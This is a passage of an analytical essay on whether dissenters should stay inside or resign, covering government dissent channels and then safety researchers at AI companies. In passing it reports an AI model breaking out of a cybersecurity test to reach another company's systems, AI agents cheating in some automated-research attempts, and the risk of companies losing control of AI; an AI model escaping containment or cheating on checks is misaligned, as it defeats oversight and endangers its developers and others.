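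Robert Bork, the solicitor general, is the best example of someone who stayed when others left. After Richardson and Ruckelshaus had gone, he dismissed Cox, and a federal judge soon ruled the dismissal illegal. Bork told Congress that if he had resigned too, most senior officials would have followed, crippling the Justice Department. Shapiro points out that Bork kept the prosecutor's staff at work and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead them, which helped make the later prosecutions possible. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged him to stay if he carried out the order. So their protest succeeded partly because Bork protected the investigation after carrying out the order. Shapiro presents Bork's choice as a sacrifice that may have kept him off the Supreme Court. But in a memoir published after his death, Bork wrote that Nixon had promised him the next vacancy on the Court.

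None of this shows how often adverse selection does serious damage. Finding out would require comparing offices that lost their dissenters with similar offices that kept them, and no one appears to have done that.

### Do resignations give others courage?

Supporters of protest resignations reply that resigning encourages other people to resist. In an interview with ASU Now, the political scientist Jennet Kirkpatrick accepts that people who leave give up influence and can be replaced. But she argues that a "resistant exit", one that draws attention to a wrong, can rally opponents inside and outside the institution. Her main historical example is the American abolitionists, some of whom resigned from office or refused to vote. The abolitionists also used many other methods, so it's hard to know how much the resignations contributed.

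Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* makes the same case for the New York prosecutors. It argues that the public lost nothing when they left, because officials could no longer restrain Trump from within in his second term. It also suggests that they inspired four of the city's deputy mayors to resign within days. But the deputies' statement mentioned the extraordinary events of recent weeks without directly accusing Adams of a corrupt bargain, so they may have been reacting to the same events as the prosecutors, rather than following their example. The article expressed hope that New York's governor would remove Adams, but she decided not to.

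Harris's and Western's resignations over Bosnia may have made it easier for Stephen Walker to leave, but his stated reason was a new partition plan. Harris left on 4 August 1993, Western on 5 August and Walker on 23 August. Walker was still prepared to defend the policy publicly after the other two had gone. He changed his mind on 20 August, when a senior official told him that the United States would press Bosnia's Muslims to accept the plan, which Serbia's president had drafted.

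Resigning can also push colleagues away. Hall Hall says that many privately shared her concerns but were content to let her take the risk. Few of Ross's colleagues contacted him after he left, and he fell out painfully with a former boss. He thinks that by resigning he implicitly told those who stayed that they were part of a lie.

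## Formal dissent channels and what they change

An official route for objecting to policy from inside, usually called a dissent channel, comes with some protection from reprisal. It ought to suit an insider who stays to moderate policy, because it involves no deceit and leaves the decision with the elected government, so the democratic objection to secret obstruction doesn't apply. Hall Hall's formal complaint about her talking points changed more than her resignation did, but the formal dissent of the twelve officers over Bosnia had no effect. Writing to a channel can also make people feel influential when they aren't, as George Ball may have felt once his colleagues had made him their official doubter.

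### Keeping dissent in the house

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War. In 1970 a group of its officers signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* describes Richard Nixon telephoning a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. The department kept them. In February 1971 it gave staff a right to dissent, and by April 1972 it had a formal procedure. William Macomber, the undersecretary in charge of the reforms, said that the right of dissent was very important, "but we want to keep it in the house". The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* concludes that the channel gave diplomats a regulated place to object and presidents a way to contain them.

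The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the channel's rules. American employees of the department and its aid agency, USAID, may use it, but contractors and foreign staff may not. The message must concern foreign policy, and the writer should have tried the ordinary routes first. Ambassadors must send it on promptly even if they disagree with it. The secretary of state's policy planning staff then pass it to the secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledge it within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Anyone who retaliates faces discipline, and supervisors may not hold a message against its author in an evaluation. But nobody has to investigate whether the author is right. The State Department also warns applicants that employees must defend the policy in public whatever they think of it.

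Diplomats don't use the channel much. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American staff in 2017, so the average works out to roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people. Low use could mean that staff are afraid to use the channel, or that they can argue with their bosses without it.

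### What Archer Blood's telegram cost him

The first test came in April 1971, before the department had worked out a procedure. The Pakistani army was killing large numbers of Bengalis in East Pakistan. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, the region's capital, sent Washington a telegram in which members of his staff (seven by Berndt and Holzer's count, 20 by another) condemned American policy and called the killing genocide. The policy did not change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the administration pressed Secretary of State William Rogers to recall Blood to Washington. The diplomats' association gave Blood an award, but he never became an ambassador.

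Blood was right about the killing, and he predicted that a new country would emerge, as Bangladesh did that December. But neither he nor Rogers knew that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China (Foreign Service Journal, 2017). This mattered a great deal to Nixon, and nobody could have given Blood an honest reply without revealing it. An insider who gets an evasive answer may therefore have made a good argument about something that wasn't driving the decision.

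### Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

In June 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to urge air strikes on Syrian government forces as a way to push the government into negotiating. Somebody leaked the memo. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's review of dissent channels at six agencies, reports that the secretary of state, John Kerry, met several of the diplomats and reportedly sympathised with them. Barack Obama did not change his policy. The United States first deliberately attacked Syrian government forces in April 2017, under a different president and after a chemical attack.

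About 1,000 employees signed the memo of January 2017 against Donald Trump's first travel ban. It also leaked, and Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, its main author, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, though she believed one colleague had suffered for the memo and quietly retired. The ban did change, but because courts blocked it, not because of the memo.

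On 13 July 2021, 23 members of the embassy staff in Kabul sent a cable through the State Department's dissent channel, warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left and urging a faster evacuation. The next day the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the Americans, too soon for the cable to have been the cause. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told senators that year that he had factored what he read in the channel into his thinking and his actions. He may have, but Kabul fell on 15 August, only 23 working days after the cable, so a reply on the channel's normal timetable could have come after the Taliban took the city.

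The Congressional Research Service concludes from the few public examples that dissent messages may rarely affect foreign policy. Its one exception is a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with prompting the 1995 peace agreement. That credit seems generous, since the agreement came three years later, after the massacre at Srebrenica. Berndt and Holzer think the channel does have an impact, by prompting reviews and shifting timetables. Holzer helped to run the channel, and outsiders can't check their claim because most of the evidence is classified.

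The clearer successes concern smaller matters. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices were confusing policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the department's leaders reconsidered how they had organised the work. A secretary of state can reorganise offices, but could not have granted what the famous messages asked for even if he agreed, because only the president could order the bombing of Syria or withdraw the travel ban.

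An insider can also underestimate what a message achieved. In 2013 José Garzón wrote to a similar channel at USAID about how few Hispanic staff the agency had, and felt his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". But Donald Steinberg, the agency's deputy head until that year, told POGO that USAID had responded by changing a hiring rule that screened out applicants without a master's degree. If he is right, nobody made sure that Garzón knew about the change, though Steinberg may be giving his agency too much credit.

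### The channel since 2025

In March 2025 more than 700 officials signed a cable asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID and restore foreign aid, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. USAID closed that July. *William R. Rivkin Award for Constructive Dissent by a Mid-Level Officer* (2025), from the diplomats' association AFSA, credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries. But one of the ten officers AFSA honoured was proud of standing up "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been", and another said that Rubio had publicly denied the cable existed. If she is right, the writers did not even get an acknowledgement that they had objected, the minimum a dissent channel is supposed to provide.

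The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), part of a manual chapter revised that April, still allows staff to use the dissent channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". But AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, relaying a New York Times report, says that training for new employees no longer mentions it. Heckman (2026), in *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*, reports that about 97 percent of diplomats who answered a union survey said morale had declined, a similar result to the year before. Unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to answer, and low morale is not the same as fear of dissenting. The channel has also recovered before, after the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* described it as dying in 1984. For now, though, diplomats have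 little reason to think it gives them much freedom to act.

### Making the minister sign

The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a British government department, is personally answerable to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend in a way that is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the permanent secretary must ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official has to carry it out, but the responsibility passes to the minister. The letters go to the national auditor, who normally tells a parliamentary committee, and the government now usually publishes them.

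In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran the overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was poor value for money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. The auditor reported on the scheme two years later, a campaign group challenged the aid in court, and in 1994 the judges ruled it unlawful. Britain still paid for the dam, out of other funds, but Lankester's objection had given outsiders evidence they could use to challenge the spending.

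The direction procedure can also fail to address what troubles an official. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda because he lacked evidence that it would deter enough people to be worth the money. Priti Patel, the home secretary, gave it. When a new government cancelled the scheme in 2024, it had cost about £700 million and four people had gone, all voluntarily. Rycroft had a good point about money, but officials can't use the procedure to object that a policy is cruel, and junior officials can't use it at all.

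Published directions probably make the procedure look weaker than it is. If a minister backs down when a permanent secretary threatens to ask for a direction, there is no letter to publish, so the public record mostly contains the cases that officials lost.

### The German duty to object

German civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. Those who doubt that an order is lawful must say so at once to their immediate superior and, if the superior insists, to the next one up. If that person confirms the order, in writing if the official asks, the official must carry it out and is relieved of responsibility. This doesn't apply if the act would violate human dignity, or if the official can see that it is a crime or a regulatory offence, so unlike Weber's rule, this one would not have excused Schlegelberger.

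Because objecting is a duty, an official who does it can say that the law left no choice, which should reduce the stigma. But Hanne Vik could use the procedure only if she thought the camps were unlawful, and her own superiors would judge her objection. If they confirm the order, she may have a legal defence, but in Lepora and Goodin's terms her contribution is unchanged because she still signs. There appears to be no national count of how often officials object or succeed, so it is hard to say whether the duty changes decisions or mainly determines who is liable.

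### Panels at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its procedure for "differing professional opinions" in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to POGO, the NRC has to resolve a disagreement, whereas the Dissent Channel only reports it to the leadership. An employee or contractor can challenge any established technical, legal or policy position. A panel of at least three people reviews the challenge. Where possible, they come from outside the chains of command involved, and one of them should come from a list the objector supplies. Everyone signs a summary of the issues so that the panel can't answer an easier question instead. A senior manager decides after reading the panel's report, and an employee can appeal to the agency's top career official.

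In 2019 the agency at first rejected an employee's objection to how it handled reactor fuel, but the employee appealed and got several processes changed. POGO found that such results are "not uncommon". But the agency's own summary, NRC (2014), does not record how often objectors won. It counts 28 cases since 2004, with 24 decided and one withdrawn. Nine of the 12 objectors who still worked at the agency answered a survey. All nine said that managers had heard their views, and seven said that the process had improved the final decision. The survey did not include people who had left in disgust.

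The NRC does much worse at protecting objectors. In a 2016 survey, every objector who replied reported some bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. The groups surveyed were small and described their own perceptions, but an engineer deciding whether to object will hear the same stories from colleagues. The two surveys are compatible, since managers can accept an argument and still resent the person who made it.

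Reviews were also slow, mostly taking 200 to 300 days between 2005 and 2013. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency cut its target from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. The agency now ranks each objection by its importance for safety and frees reviewers from other work. Its head of operations says that reviews will be just as thorough. A quick answer is more useful to an objector than one that comes after the reactor is licensed. But Congress and the president had pressed for the change to speed up licensing, and even 21 working days is not long to investigate a hard technical dispute. Staff may also be raising fewer objections. Between 2010 and 2018 they used this route and a related one for draft decisions about 18 times a year in total, and the agency now puts the figure at ten or fewer.

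### What makes a channel alter decisions

A duty to reply does little by itself. The State Department must reply to dissent, but former diplomats told POGO that the replies may simply restate existing policy. The NRC's signed summary of issues is a better safeguard, because anyone can compare it with the reply.

When outsiders can see the record of an objection, those with power can act on it even if the leadership rejected it, as the auditor and the court did over Pergau. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a dissent by Thomas Boyatt, who had criticised American policy before Turkey invaded Cyprus. Secretary of State Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. Boyatt later served twice as an ambassador, but wrote that he had "been haunted" by his choice to keep the dissent inside. But when the State Department agreed in 2023 to show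 the Kabul cable to members of Congress, The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* called it a betrayal of tradition, and a former ambassador told POGO that people may not write the truth if they fear it will come out. The NRC lets objectors ask for publication with or without their names, which seems a sensible compromise.

A dissent channel's strength also depends on who makes the final decision. At the Department of Energy, a manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from a review panel's advice. At NASA, an objection usually puts the decision on hold, and a manager who goes ahead anyway must accept responsibility for the risk. These rules work because engineers and managers both want the project to succeed. No equivalent panel reviews whether to ban travellers from seven countries, and an elected president could fairly object to one that could overrule him. The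 strongest channels are therefore available mainly for technical mistakes, which leaders often want to hear about, and much less for the policies that moderating insiders think are seriously wrong.

Protection from retaliation means little until someone has relied on it and kept their career. In the 1990s, the State Department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates for using the Dissent Channel. She received a formal reprimand and kept her post. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told the Project On Government Oversight that, as of 2020, nobody had tested whether the law protected people who used such channels.

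An insider like Vik could still use a channel to test the first premise of her argument for staying. Before writing, she should note what she is asking for, whether the reader can grant it, and the latest date an answer would be useful. If that date passes without a reply, or the reply only repeats the policy, she has good evidence that this route gives her no room, and she shouldn't count the message as an achievement of staying.

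## How working at an AI company differs from serving a government

Hanne Vik and Tomas Lind work for ministers whom voters can remove, under rules written for civil servants. A safety researcher, whose job at an AI company is to study or reduce the dangers of its systems, can give the same argument for staying, but the facts behind each premise differ. People deciding whether to take these jobs have long argued about some of the differences, such as whether safety work helps sell the product. Other differences, including that there is no electorate and that the harm is uncertain, are inferences from the historical cases.

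### No voters, and no need to carry on

By secretly softening the rule, Lind would have overruled the people who voted for it. A researcher who argues against a product launch, or works slowly on it, opposes a chief executive and perhaps some shareholders. Her duty to obey is therefore weaker than Lind's, so the permission premise is easier to satisfy. She still isn't entitled to deceive anyone. She agreed to do the job honestly, and if she secretly sabotaged a model, she would be deciding for the public with no more authority than her managers have.

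A researcher also lacks an excuse available to an official, who can say that the public chose the policy and is entitled to have it carried out. She can say only that the law allows her company's plans, and AI companies have tried to shape that law. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

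If Vik's whole ministry resigned, the government would also have to replace them, because people would still want passports and pensions. An AI company could stop its work, so staff who defend carrying on have to argue that rivals would continue anyway. Suppose a company is 24 months from building a dangerous system and its closest rival is 27 months away. If the company stopped, the world would gain at most three months and lose whatever extra care the company would have taken. Staff can defend carrying on only if that extra care is worth more than the delay. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, accepts that making one's own company more powerful might be good, but warns that this can't be true of every company at once.

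One resignation won't stop a company, so the argument that a researcher should stay because her replacement would be worse depends on who would get her job. According to the same essay, far more people want to join these safety teams than the teams can hire, and the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. Schlegelberger's successor was a zealot whom Hitler wanted, but a safety team would more likely hire another safety researcher. That weakens the argument for staying, unless managers are looking for someone who objects less.

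### Research that also helps the product

Lind reduces the harm of a policy by writing a milder version of it, whereas a safety researcher usually produces a finding or a technique and the company decides how to use it. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. A model that resists attacks and follows instructions may be less dangerous, but it is also easier to sell. Ellen adds that managers can order safety researchers to do work they did not agree to do, and fire them if they refuse.

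The balance premise therefore has to include any speed the research gives the company. Government cases have this problem too, to some extent, since Lind's milder draft was much more likely to pass. But safety research can do good that Vik's exemptions can't. If a company publishes a technique, its competitors can use it too, so the work may reduce danger even if the researcher's own employer ignores it. How much the work helps the product depends on the project. A test that reveals a dangerous ability probably helps sales less than a method that makes the model more reliable, though Ellen warns that the test's findings can inspire colleagues to build new abilities.

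### A catastrophe that may never happen

Vik signs orders that send 700 people a year to the camps, and she can read their names. Safety researchers worry most about a catastrophe for everyone, and informed people disagree about whether it will happen. If it would kill all eight billion people, a researcher whose work lowered its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If her work also sped up the company, and this raised the probability by two in a million, it would cause 16,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure either change, so a researcher who wants to stay can easily choose figures that support staying.

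It is easier to defend a safety researcher's taking part than that of an official whose government locks people up, because exposing people to a small risk is a different wrong from locking them up. Margalit's ban on agreements that establish cruelty and humiliation hardly seems to apply. However, she helps put at risk billions of people who have no say in what the company does. *Reasons for and against* says it is reasonable to feel bad about working at such a company, even in a safety role and even if the consequences might be good.

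Judging when to leave is harder for a safety researcher than it was for Lösener, who asked for a transfer after he heard about the massacre near Riga. The researcher may not get such clear evidence until it is too late. There are smaller warnings, such as the incident in July 2026 when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But staff can treat an incident like this as a reason to leave or as a fault they should stay to fix. *Reasons for and against* also predicts that researchers' views will drift towards those of their colleagues, perhaps without their noticing, though it allows that the colleagues could be right. Owning company shares may push researchers' views the same way.

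### Leaving, and lending a name

*Reasons for and against* points out that safety researchers can often find related work outside the AI companies. METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes test models for dangerous abilities, and they can say openly that a company was wrong to release one. The independent group Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, and the companies took it up later. A lawyer who leaves the interior ministry, by contrast, can't go on drafting its rules elsewhere. Researchers therefore need a stronger case than most officials to claim that they couldn't achieve more outside.

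Some research needs models and computing power that only the companies have. Outside evaluators also depend on cooperation from inside the companies. The EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with a model, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If all the safety-minded staff left, evaluators might find nobody willing to explain the model to them. A researcher who leaves may also strengthen a rival by joining it, which officials who resign seldom do.

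Whether a safety researcher stays or leaves also affects how far people trust the company. Ellen argued that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. A writer from 80,000 Hours disagreed that taking these jobs does harm, and said that even jobs outside safety can be the best step for some of the charity's readers. A commenter then asked whether the charity created a "halo effect" for the companies by recommending them. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people refused the jobs, the companies would still use safety for publicity, slightly less effectively, and would have fewer staff warning them of danger.

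That reply works better for an unknown researcher than for a famous one. The company can hire someone else to run a famous researcher's experiments, but the replacement may not have the same reputation, so the company could lose credibility when she leaves. Birx lent the White House credibility in a similar way. A researcher may be able to limit how much credibility she lends her employer by criticising it while she still works there. Civil servants mostly can't do this, though companies also differ widely in how much they let staff say.

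### What the law protects

American companies can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason (at-will employment), while most career civil servants can demand a reason and appeal. Federal law also protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this law does not cover private companies, whose staff are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. A warning that a lawful AI system is too dangerous usually falls outside those protections, so a researcher may be less free to object than her legal duties alone would suggest.

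Confidentiality agreements can restrict what people say even after they leave a company. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped this demand after the press reported on its agreements.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills the gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, every employee may now report a developer that breaks the law's safety rules, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risks or ignoring its own published safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who probably include most safety researchers, may also report dangers that break no law. But the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or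 over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Employees who report smaller dangers have no clear protection unless the company has also broken a law.

SB 53 gives contractors no whistleblower protections, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* notes that early drafts did. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but employees can also sue. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

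The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. The company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This should stop a manager from suppressing a warning. Unlike the American nuclear regulator's procedure, the law doesn't require a panel to decide whether the employee was right.

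Some AI companies already had internal channels for raising concerns. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, while xAI said it had one but kept it private. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic planned to publish its policy and that OpenAI's channels ran through its own legal team, which would have to defend the company against any complaint. OpenAI then expanded its policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the expanded policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company.

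In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests above safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they replied that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

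Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right, but the case exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to private evaluators. Staff who help evaluators may therefore have no protection under SB 53 if their employer later decides they revealed too much.

Some other places offer better protection. New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of serious danger to even one person, and since August 2026 EU law has given enforceable protection to AI company staff whose contracts it governs. A bill from US Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senators were still arguing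 over other parts of that bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

### When AI agents do the research

Governments have always needed people to carry out their policies, but AI companies may come to need fewer safety researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again. Their best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not seen.

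Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers then had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same tests. They offered ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. More importantly, people had chosen the faults and the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is too hard to check in this way. Agents could produce convincing work containing errors that neither they nor humans notice, and a company could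 then wrongly believe its next model was safe.

Neither paper discusses whether researchers should stay at AI companies, but their results affect several premises of the argument. Where tests already exist, a researcher's successor may be a set of agents, and her own experiments will matter less whether she stays or leaves. Her labour also gives her less bargaining power. Arendt argued that no leader can act unless other people do the work, and Bethe later urged scientists to withhold their skills. Either kind of refusal would do less harm to a company that can buy research for $4 an hour, so a threat by its researchers to resign together is probably more effective now than it will be in a few years.

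An insider's say in decisions may matter more. Someone still has to choose which dangers to test for, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and delay a release if it isn't. The first premise depends less on the quality of her research than on whether anyone must listen to her objections. If managers listened mainly because she was hard to replace, she could lose that influence along with her other work. Companies can also automate some of the checking. In Chen and colleagues' project, AI models approved the agents' code and looked for cheating, which they found in 2.4 percent of attempts.

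### The nearest historical case

Bethe's work on the hydrogen bomb is the closest government parallel to safety research at an AI company. He feared a weapon that did not yet exist, expected a rival to build it, and hoped that by staying near the work he could argue for restraint. But he was helping to build the weapon itself, whereas a safety researcher is at least supposed to make her company's systems less dangerous, so her case for staying may on balance be stronger than his. He also worked for an elected government with no product to sell, unlike a researcher at a company. And Los Alamos was so short of theorists that Bethe could have slowed the work by refusing to join it, which a researcher may not be able to do if her company can use AI agents instead.

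## Judging safety researchers' reasons for staying

Four years after joining the hydrogen bomb project, Bethe wrote down his reasons for joining. Several AI researchers have published theirs within days of leaving a company, or before starting at one, so we can compare their reasons with the six premises before anyone knows the outcome.

### Anthropic in September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought the safety work there was inadequate to the pressure the company was under, but Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether.

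Coxon trained models rather than working on their safety. The balance premise counted against his staying, because his ordinary work sped up the race he objected to. According to Mills, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He gave up money but not much influence. As with Stephen Walker of the Croatia desk, leaving was the better choice if his protest did even a little good. A safety researcher with a say in the company's decisions would give up more influence by leaving.

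Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that Marks said companies carry on regardless because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

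That replacement argument is about whether Anthropic should stay in the race, not whether Marks should stay at Anthropic. Even if the company is right to stay in the race, some of its researchers might do more good elsewhere. If the company is wrong, a researcher might still be right to stay and limit the harm. In the statements the press quoted, neither man said why he personally should stay.

Their replies had an effect that a resignation could not have had. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport writes that former employees had made such claims before, and that he was more shocked to hear current staff agree. He doubts that systems like today's can become superintelligent, but he still suggested that Congress might act. The two researchers had made their employer look irresponsible, whereas the usual worry is that safety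 researchers make their employer look responsible. Newport was also unfair to them, as Friedrich Reck was to Moltke, when he accused them of declaring that they had "no interest in stopping", which they had not said.

Hubinger and Marks may not have needed much freedom to speak as they did. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase. A company whose leaders warn about AI loses little when its staff do the same. Hubinger went a bit further and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence, though he added that it was trying its best. Criticism of a particular decision by Anthropic would have been a better test of how freely they could speak.

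Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers at AI companies who feel trapped. They think that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton agrees about the danger, but he doubts that anyone will find the political will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is improving. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He was joining METR, the independent evaluator, to help show that outside checks are possible.

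Benton's decision depended on the alternatives premise. He said he saw more important work to do outside Anthropic, but did not say his work there had been useless. His reasoning also gives some of his former colleagues a reason to stay. METR still needs people inside the companies to explain the companies' models, and Hubinger, who used to manage Benton, is well placed to do so. Both men may have chosen correctly, just as Richardson's protest over Watergate worked partly because Bork stayed.

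### Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until late September 2026, then published an essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company was moving too fast between launches to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

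Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports tell the public how a model did in safety tests. The tests may affect whether the company releases the model, but the report comes out with the model, after that decision. If Robinson is right that OpenAI was careless, his reports may have made its launches look more careful than they were. Newland came to believe something similar about the executive orders she had corrected for Trump.

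He also objected to the company's method of releasing a system first, then looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. This is a problem for any safety researcher whose job is to fix faults as they appear, because each repair, though useful, also helps to justify the next launch.

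Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, said this about OpenAI before Robinson did, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2026) compares his post with Coxon's. Robinson was already at the company when Leike left, and stayed for more than two years afterward. He may have done a lot of good in that time, or things may have become worse after Leike left. He may also have kept putting off his departure, as Thomson's colleagues did during the Vietnam War. Robinson could help outsiders decide which explanation is right by naming launches that his team delayed or changed.

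### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The fullest defence of working at an AI company is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, explains his decision. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and moved in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave.

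Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading AI company can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and sharing evidence of danger. So, like Hubinger, he is not clearly an insider who stays to moderate a company he opposes.

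But Carlsmith says his decision does not depend on Anthropic doing more good than harm. He thinks someone may work at a harmful institution if their own work there does good. He accepts that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, and that the good her own work does has to outweigh any harm she adds in this way.

Suppose a company does 5,000 units of harm overall, and one more employee makes everything it does 0.02 percent more effective. She adds 1 unit of harm just by being a competent employee. If her own project prevents 3 units, she does good by working there. She would also do good if the company were beneficial, so she doesn't need to know which it is. But if her project prevents only half a unit, she makes things worse at a harmful company and better at a beneficial one, so she does need to know, and Carlsmith himself finds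 that question hard to answer. His argument therefore works best for people whose own projects are unusually valuable, and many people will think theirs are.

Carlsmith recognises that taking part may be wrong even if the results are good. He relies mostly on intuition to judge this. He knows people at AI companies, including Hubinger, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. That is weak support, because his critics dispute whether people like Hubinger are right to be there.

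He is more sceptical about room. He says he is wary of any story about doing good that relies on Anthropic acting at significant cost to its commercial success. That would include stories in which Anthropic pauses development or supports strict regulation, since either could be very expensive. His own work on Claude's behaviour may not need such sacrifices.

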